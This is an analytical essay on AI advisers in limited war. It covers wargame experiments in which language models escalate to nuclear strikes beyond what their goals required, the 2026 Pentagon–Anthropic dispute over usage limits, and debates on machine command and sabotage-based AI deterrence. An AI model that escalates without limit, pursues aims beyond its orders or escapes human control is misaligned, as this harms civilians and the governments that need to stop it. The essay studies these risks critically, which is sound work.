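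The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Answers also varied when the same escalation prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

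### Launching when already ahead

A third experiment is the closest to the border example, in which an agent had a small aim and no limit on its means. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country that was competing with a rival for a resource. The country only had to hold more of the resource than its rival after one last move. It had nuclear weapons and the rival did not, so a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Touchent presented the task as an academic game, told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality.

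In one scenario, the model's country already held 55 per cent of the resource and its rival held 10. Matching the rival's strongest conventional move would change nothing, so the country would win. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs. In one, it explained that any other move risked "leaving residual uncertainty", although matching the rival already guaranteed a win. But the prompt set no penalty for launching, so the goal of winning gave the model no reason to prefer a conventional victory.

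The same model therefore looks harmless or reckless depending on the task.

| Experiment | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an action, with no score | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Gain territory, with more turns to come | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Hold more territory by a fixed turn | All games |
| Touchent, in English | Hold more of a resource after one last move | All runs |

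Payne's figures again include threats against cities, and the experiments used different settings, so the exact numbers are not comparable. But differences this large are hard to explain by settings alone.

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like a bounded agent in some conditions. When run in English, it never launched if its side was ahead or level, and in one of the level runs it wrote that it would accept a tie to avoid nuclear destruction. When its side was certain to lose, it launched in 90 per cent of runs, although only a share of an invented mineral was at stake.

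Language also affected how often some models launched. In Japanese, Opus launched in 43 per cent of the losing runs, and in some of the others its output explicitly accepted defeat. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, Touchent gave it the same English prompt but instructed it to reason in English in some runs and in Japanese in others. It launched in 93 per cent of the runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent of those with Japanese reasoning. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

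### Telling a model to be careful

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to reduce escalation by adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. They reran the 2024 wargame, in which eight countries choose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days, with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing every country. They expected the model to be hard to restrain because its makers had done little to train it against harmful answers.

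Asking the model to think privately about how to pursue its aims without provoking unwanted responses lowered the average escalation score by 28 per cent. Asking it to think about strategies for de-escalation lowered the score by 57 per cent and ended nuclear use. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered the score by 48 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent, so general knowledge of the danger helped much less than an instruction to consider it before acting.

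Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that simple instructions can make a model escalate less in a crisis that starts from a neutral situation. They did not test crises involving an invasion or a deadline. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they cannot say how much restraint set those aims back. The same model, with the same instruction, played all eight countries, whereas a real government can instruct only its own adviser.

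### Choosing between a restrained and an aggressive adviser

A defence ministry that looked only at Payne's win rates would buy the aggressive model as an adviser. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models by escalating steadily. GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in those games, but it held back and lost to opponents that exploited its restraint.

But a win in the tournament says nothing about whether the prize was worth the risk. Suppose a government values the prize at *V* and puts the harm of a strategic nuclear attack, including any retaliation, at *H*. GPT-5.2 without a deadline won none of its four games against other models, and none of them reached strategic war. With a deadline it won three-quarters of its eight games, and at least two of the eight ended in a strategic attack. If these were two advisers for sale, the aggressive one would be the better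 choice only when

0.75*V* > 0.25*H*, or *V* > *H*/3

Few governments would value a mineral concession a third as much as avoiding a nuclear war. The numbers come from a handful of games in different scenarios, so they only illustrate the comparison. Even so, the win rate does not include *H*.

Claude seems to offer at most a partial way round this. It escalated hard but never chose strategic nuclear war, usually stopping at 850, the threat to destroy cities. This was a real limit, but a very high one. Any accident that escalated two or more steps from there would have meant an attack on cities, and Claude avoided one partly by luck. The limit also didn't help against an opponent with a deadline. Claude won only two of its six games with deadlines, losing all three against GPT-5.2.

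The outcome depends as much on the opponent's adviser as on one's own. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level in four turns and finished their game in seven. The two games used different scenarios, so the models may not explain all of the difference. But restraint worked when both sides practised it, and a side that practised it alone lost. A bounded government faces the same difficulty against a maximizing agent. A state that expects an aggressive opponent may want a firmer adviser than GPT-5.2 was in the open-ended games, but it would still want one that could recommend a concession.

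A ministry that wants a restrained AI adviser cannot confirm that restraint by testing the model in calm conditions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would both have passed such a test. Useful tests put the model on the last turn of a losing game, repeat the question many times, and use the model's working language and the country it will advise. They should also count a limited settlement as a possible success and state a penalty for war, because otherwise they reward the behaviour the ministry wants to avoid. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such stress tests are the proper use of open-ended wargames today, and that no wargame involving language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

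Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, as Payne expected, and the older models' behavior may not carry over. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested a later generation on a scenario in which a missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians and stood among 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 destroyed the battery in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. A government would have to test the exact version it meant to use and retest it after every update.

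## What the United States and China ask of military AI

Before a ministry can test an AI adviser, it has to decide what it wants from one. The US government set out part of what it wants on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war on Iran, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page strategy for military AI. By early March he had declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company insisted on two limits on the military's use of Claude. China has published less about what it wants from AI, but its officers have written at length about keeping wars under control.

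### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), committed the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to "Military AI Dominance". Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that his staff had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

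In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and the sentences around it are about adoption rates and development cycles, so he may have meant only that offices should not wait until everybody agrees. If he did mean AI alignment, he was accepting some risk that military systems would pursue the wrong goals, before any war had forced him to.

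Hegseth's practical orders all favour speed. The department should have the newest commercial models running within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and on its "mission impact". Usage is a proxy measure, since a tool can be widely used without bringing a war closer to its political object. Mission impact might correct for that, but Hegseth left others to work out how to measure it.

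The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* describes seven leading projects. Agent Network, the project closest to the agents discussed here, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from a fixed posture into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". McNamara's officials wanted much the same from Rolling Thunder. The one-line description of Project Grant omits what the pressure is supposed to obtain.

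The public text does not call for agents that choose their own goals or seek advantage without end. It also does not require a cap on an agent's effort, a way to halt one, or a person's approval before an attack. The classified annexes may address some of this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Hegseth did not mention the directive, but he ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. Because the directive is departmental policy, the new board could in principle waive it. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Involvement" could mean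 approving every strike or only switching the system on.

The armed services passed this demand on to their own forces. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao promised an "AI-first" fleet when the U.S. Navy issued its own strategy. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told his officers in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that carrying out the strategy was "not optional". Congress also wanted the military to adopt AI, but with more supervision. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that both armed services committees drafted provisions for the 2026 defence authorization act that called for rules for governing AI and teams to assess and oversee the models.

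### Colby's version of limited war

Elbridge Colby, Hegseth's under secretary for policy, had spent years arguing that America must learn to fight within limits. The Senate confirmed him in April 2025 to the post, which is responsible for defence strategy. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, released in January 2026, two weeks after the AI memorandum, reflects his priorities. It puts defending the American homeland first and deterring China second, and it disclaims any wish to dominate or humiliate China. A country can consistently want dominant weapons for a modest purpose, but the officials who write the AI requirements would have to know about that purpose.

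In his 2015 National Interest essay, *America Must Prepare for 'Limited War'*, Colby assumed that nuclear powers would want to limit any war between them, and argued that they would compete over the limits. Russia might seize part of a Baltic state, declare its own territory off limits, and move its air-defence missiles in and out of the fighting as needed. China might likewise declare its mainland off limits while firing from it at ships and aircraft around Taiwan. If America accepted such a rule, it could lose the battle, and if it ignored the rule without offering another, the enemy might use a nuclear weapon and appear to be defending itself.

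Colby wanted the United States to prepare its own proposals for limits on a war, become better than its enemies at fighting within them, and then leave the other side with the "onus of escalation". Winning would mean something like getting China to back down from an invasion of Taiwan. He disagreed with some Americans' conclusion that their country should fight only when it can fight without restraint. He thought this was a bluff that enemies would test, because few American interests are worth an unrestrained war, and China or Russia could take what they wanted in steps too small to provoke one.

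An American agent that broke the limit first would wreck this strategy, since the onus would fall back on Washington. The agent would have to leave valuable targets alone because of how Beijing would see an attack on them, and an agent scored on targets or territory has no reason to do that. Within the limit, however, Colby wanted every advantage the rules allow. A government could follow his advice and still order an agent that maximizes within set limits, much as the Joint Chiefs restricted their commander in Korea but told him to inflict the greatest possible losses there. Colby also thought the United States could hardly regain control around Taiwan without suppressing some of the weapons on the mainland, so Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about where the limit was.

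### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the terms of that use in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a looser usage policy than the commercial version. It allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the defence department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. With the prohibitions in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement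 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for all staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product, but its argument about surveillance is closer to a political judgement, which a government has more reason to resent from a supplier.

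Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days. After that he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

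Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months, and Hegseth forbade military contractors from doing business with the company. The war on Iran began the next day, and Claude, running inside Maven, suggested targets. Neither of Anthropic's limits barred this use, because people approved the strikes. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close here".

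In the government's four-page justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and said the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of its two prohibitions on Claude's use. If he remembered the meeting correctly, this is the government's best evidence. Commanders would not want to ask a software company for permission during a battle, but the calls would have concerned only the prohibited uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operations.

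### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which sent Anthropic to two courts.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Decision | For Anthropic on almost all its claims | For the government, by two judges to one |
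| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic and had no real basis for expecting sabotage | Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations |

Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but held that it could not punish Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

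In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The result depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with secret, hostile acts, and that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

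In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reason, that judges should not manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A limit that depends on a court's protection is therefore likely to be weakest in wartime, when it is most needed.

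On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

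### Who may limit the commander's tools?

Clausewitz gives Hegseth a good argument. If force must serve the government's policy, a company has no standing to limit its use, however sensible the company's views. Truman dismissed a general who wanted to widen a war against the government's policy, and a supplier that limits the scope of a war interferes with the same authority. In a post that MeriTalk quotes, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

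But MacArthur was a commissioned officer who owed the president obedience, while Anthropic was a company selling a product. It declined to sell that product for two purposes and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth could have accepted the offer and kept all his authority over the war. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who presumably care about civilian control of the military, filed a brief supporting the company. The principle of political subordination gives a government good grounds for changing suppliers, but much weaker grounds for trying to ruin the old one.

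The same principle also counts against a weapon with its own drive to win. A president who wants to control a war needs weapons that stop when he tells them to and do not pursue aims of their own. Amodei was warning that nobody could yet promise this of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. The judges who later ruled for the government raised a similar concern at the hearing in May, where Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's position is hard to follow, however, because it had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind. If being a black box were enough to disqualify a model, the department would also have to remove Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok from GenAI.mil.

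The government feared a model that did too little. Hegseth's lawyers described Claude refusing an order or failing in mid-battle. In 2025 the commercial version did refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. The government put much less emphasis on the danger of a model doing more than its commander wanted, although the earlier experiments with language models suggest that this danger is at least as serious. Officials who worry only about refusals will choose models that refuse less, and may unintentionally end up with something close to a maximizing agent.

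The demand for "all lawful uses" concerns who sets the limits, and a president could meet it with an agent trained to stop wherever he chose. But it leaves the law as the only outside limit, and the law is unclear in the hardest cases, as the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons showed. The dispute was also over a contract, which restrains the people using a model but does not change the model. A clause against autonomous killing would not have made Claude stop at a border. Training might, but a government that distrusts its supplier will also distrust the limits the supplier trains into the model, and will want to test them or write its own.

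Competition weakens a supplier's limits further. Suppose the department can buy from four companies, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of keeping the same limit. The limit binds the department only if all four keep it, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth broke with Anthropic. That agreement came with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". Anthropic kept its limits and lost the department as a customer, so those limits no longer restrain the department.

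### Local war and war control in China

Chinese planners under Mao expected a major nuclear war soon. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping concluded that a world war was unlikely for some time, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) began to prepare for "local wars", which are limited in area and purpose and would probably break out on China's borders. America beat Iraq easily in 1991, which alarmed Chinese officers, and in 1993 Jiang Zemin told them to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. By 2015 the government's defence white paper referred to "informationized" local wars, which depend on networks and data, and the 2019 paper added that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon.

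"War control" is the related doctrine of keeping such a war within bounds. The PLA's Academy of Military Science explains it in successive editions of a textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*. Leaders should prevent a war if they can. If they cannot, they should regulate its aims, targets, methods, pace and area, and end it at a moment that suits them. Most of this resembles Osgood's thinking. Schelling might have objected that it neglects the enemy's part in keeping a war limited, because Chinese writers tend to present control as something a well-led side achieves by seizing the initiative and keeping it. Burgess Laird, in a 2017 study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, warned that the fast, heavy opening blows needed to seize the initiative could themselves cause escalation.

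Chinese military doctrine is thoroughly political. In 1938 Mao adapted Clausewitz, calling war "politics with bloodshed", and wrote that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The PLA still belongs to the Communist Party, not the state. A weapon that pursued its own goals would violate this principle as much as a disobedient general would. But the principle requires obedience to the Party and does not limit how much violence the Party can order.

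China has fought limited wars. In 1962 it defeated Indian troops in the Himalayas, declared a ceasefire and pulled back from much of the ground it had taken. In February 1979 it invaded northern Vietnam after letting other governments know that the operation would be limited. It kept its air force out of the battle, lost many thousands of men and withdrew within a month, claiming to have taught Vietnam a lesson. In both wars Chinese leaders set the limit themselves and could describe the result at home however they wished.

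### What Chinese officers write about AI and what China buys

After a computer program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some PLA authors began to imagine machines that would outthink human commanders. Elsa Kania collected their arguments in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), including the prediction that combat would one day become too fast for people to direct. Combat that fast would leave leaders little time to adjust the pace and aims of a war, which war control requires.

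Other Chinese experts are more doubtful. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which experts complained of poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Some feared that AI would cause escalation. The Party does not like to delegate, which should make it wary of autonomous agents. But it also has a low opinion of many of its officers, whom official publications have accused of being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. An AI system that carried out orders exactly might look safer to Party leaders than a colonel using his own judgement.

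In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its diplomats defined such a weapon by five features: it kills, it works without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it strikes indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. The third and fifth features describe some of the most serious dangers of a maximizing agent. But a weapon seems to need all five to qualify, so a maximizing agent with an off switch would remain legal. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is clearer, but it doesn't cover conventional war.

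Purchasing records show what an army owns better than doctrine does. The Georgetown centre examined public PLA purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI, for bounded uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair. The most sensitive contracts are secret, however, and public ones seldom describe what a system is scored on. At its military parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but spectators could not tell how much any of them decides for itself. There is better evidence for the United States, which has also used AI for bounded work, including Maven and Claude in a war. Agent Network is still mainly an instruction to build something.

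### A local war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be local by the Chinese definition. The fighting might stay within a few hundred miles of the island, and neither the United States nor China would be trying to overthrow the other. The stakes could still be existential for the leaders in Beijing. The Party regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, a 2005 law provides for "non-peaceful means" if the island secedes, and Xi has made unification part of the national rejuvenation on which he bases the Party's claim to rule. A leader who tried to take Taiwan and failed might lose his office, and the Party might lose its hold on the country. Colby hopes for a limited success in which China gives up its invasion and goes home, but Chinese leaders may fear that outcome most. American planners had likewise expected a limited war with Iran, whose leaders treated it as a fight for survival.

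This may exaggerate the danger. The Party controls the news, and it presented its costly and inconclusive 1979 campaign against Vietnam as a success. Over Taiwan, the Party could begin with a blockade or seize a small island, so that it could still claim a gain if it had to stop. But Taiwan matters far more to the Chinese public than the Vietnamese border did, and a sunken invasion fleet would be hard to explain away.

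Even leaders who feared for the regime would have reason to want an agent they could stop. Defeat might end the Party's rule, but a nuclear war could destroy the country. As the border example showed, their choice depends on how much worse they consider one than the other. American targeting could take that choice away from them. The DF-26, a Chinese missile that can reach Guam, carries either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In 2017 the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that an American campaign against China's conventional forces might also damage its nuclear forces and lead Beijing to think that Washington meant to disarm it. An American agent scored on missile launchers destroyed would have no reason to distinguish between the two warheads unless instructed to, and it might be unable to tell which one a launcher carried.

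## Arguments that the AI race is a matter of national survival

Some strategists think that falling behind in AI could cost a state its independence, with or without a war over Taiwan. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the best people. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They reply that a state could lose such a race, but that racing could itself start a war or leave the winner unable to control what it had built. Other writers weigh these dangers very differently, and their proposals include mutual sabotage and mutual restraint.

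### Lacey's case for machine command

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, is worried about losing. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of future wars. He thinks that any military will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", where they approve each action, or "on the loop", where they watch and can step in. His argument runs as follows:

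1. AGI will probably arrive by 2035. Even if it doesn't, the American military has enough recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train an AI that is as good at war.
2. When two such systems fight, thousands of drone swarms and millions of software agents will act faster than any staff can follow.
3. A side that slows down so that a person can intervene gives the enemy time to destroy its forces.
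4. Each side must therefore put its human judgement into the system before the fighting starts.

Lacey wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. But he also wants the machines to defend themselves without authorisation. In his scenario, they protect their own networks and launch massive attacks on the enemy's networks in the same few seconds, so a false alarm could still start a war.

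Lacey expects critics to say that factories and supply chains will slow all this down. He answers that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's. This is a good answer about the supply of drones, but it doesn't show that the first battles will settle the war. He accepts that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and that soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. If so, a country that paused might lose a battle without losing the war, and his third step is weaker than it looks.

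James Johnson took the opposite view in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). He argued that AI could not reliably help people make strategic judgements, let alone make those judgements for them, and that armies would need human involvement more as they came to depend on machines. AI has proved more capable than he thought, but people still need to set a war's aims even if a machine predicts well. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, supports Lacey on a narrower point. It argues that people working at machine speed will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the AI or change its settings without permission, so they will only appear to be in control.

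### Can commander's intent carry a political limit?

Commander's intent is normally a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. It lets subordinates use their initiative when their orders no longer fit. If an officer is sent to seize a bridge and finds that the enemy has blown it up, he can look for another crossing because he knows the army needs to get over the river.

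A commander's statement of intent can be short because officers interpret it using their training and conscience. Lacey acknowledges that machines may not do the same, and warns that his system would pursue its instructions "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations" unless officers wrote those considerations in. His version of the statement would probably run to tens of thousands of pages. Teams of people and AI systems would test it in thousands of simulations and keep revising it in peacetime. The commander would give no further orders once the war began.

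Some political limits could still hold, because a machine can check a ban on nuclear weapons, or on strikes beyond a certain river, as fast as it checks anything else. Schelling thought enemies could recognise clear limits like these without talking.

A government would find it harder to specify in advance what a war is worth. Truman's government enlarged its aim in Korea and then reduced it within eleven months, after the fighting had shown what unification would require. A government's last order could include a rule to stop at a certain level of losses, but after giving that order the government could not reconsider its aim or accept an offer of peace that nobody had foreseen.

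Lacey's own example shows how the political object could disappear. If losses in the Taiwan Strait were very heavy, his command agents could bring in forces from other regions, or abandon the Strait "in search of better opportunities elsewhere". They might give up the island the war was about, or spread the fighting to a new region, without asking anyone. He says they would still be following the overall intent, but an intent loose enough to allow this hardly contains a political object.

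A government could let machines fight each engagement and still require a person's approval to widen the war, attack a new class of target or leave the theatre. Such decisions rarely need machine speed. A cyberattack may take milliseconds, but a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 45 minutes to cross 150 kilometres of sea, and moving large forces between regions takes days. Lacey's design could include human approval, since he gives each command agent a set level of authority, and he rules it out only because he assumes that every pause is fatal.

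### Sabotage as a source of restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also begin with the danger of losing, but they expect it to produce a standoff. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

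"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state would most likely reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of research would take a year. The first state to succeed might learn to find its rivals' submarines and mobile missiles, or to shoot down whatever they launched, and so escape nuclear retaliation.

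A state with far more powerful AI than its rivals would have them at its mercy if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore want to stop it from building such AI, and they have the means. Spies can recruit insiders to corrupt the training data, hackers can quietly spoil a training run or shut down the cooling, and missiles can hit a data centre. Putting the computers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would not keep out hackers or traitors.

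A government that foresees all this should decide not to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear the order in which they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow process of AI improving AI under international supervision.

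MAIM resembles limited war because the attacker wants to stop one project, not overthrow a government, and each step is supposed to warn the other side of the next. American officials hoped the graduated bombing of North Vietnam would send similar warnings, but Hanoi did not interpret it as they intended.

The plan restrains only bids for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want armed forces to adopt drones and use AI for command and cyberattack. They would require human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, though not for every small engagement. This is meant to prevent a "flash war", in which one machine's small mistake sets off reprisals before anyone can intervene. Lacey would remove this safeguard from the opening battles, where it would matter most.

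### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has begun. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM has no such line. A state could enlarge its data centres a little at a time and never give its rivals a clear moment to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that the scheme needs a stage of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Abecassis thinks a recursion might last only days or weeks.

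Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years, and that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is visible, while an AI company might not itself know in which week its research stopped depending on people.

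A group at RAND, an American research institute, raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged, so why not try? If *V* is the value of success, *q* the chance that sabotage works, and *S* whatever else the attempt costs when it fails, then trying is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *S*

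If a state loses nothing when its attempt is sabotaged (*S* is zero), any chance of success is enough to justify trying. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *S* must be more than a ninth of *V*, the value of success, to deter the attempt. That is a large loss when success means dominance over every rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, in effect, that *S* is large, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, would reveal its intentions and would face worse attacks later. They also think the threat would be useful even if it only steered a rival away from the most dangerous methods.

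The comparison they draw with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme has since become less encouraging. Five months after they published it, the United States was at war with Iran, and the bombing did not settle the nuclear question. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

Better security could also make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage quietly, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop well-financed terrorists but not the best foreign intelligence services, which is awkward for a government that also fears theft.

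Delaney later reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but even if each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be only about half.

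### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses the assumptions behind the AI race to argue against racing. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the danger, did not know how far the project had progressed, or thought they could win themselves. But if they did not understand the danger, there would be no race. Such a huge project would also be very hard to hide, and rivals who expected to win would be too close behind for the United States to slow down for safety.

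The same assumptions make loss of control more likely and more harmful. A lead can be decisive only if the AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and that speed also leaves its makers little time to develop ways of controlling it. Loss of control would do more harm because an AI that can defeat every other army can also defeat its owner's.

Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people who commanded it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy, which advocates of racing say they want to protect. Prussia's conservatives had a similar fear when they preferred a weaker army to an armed population.

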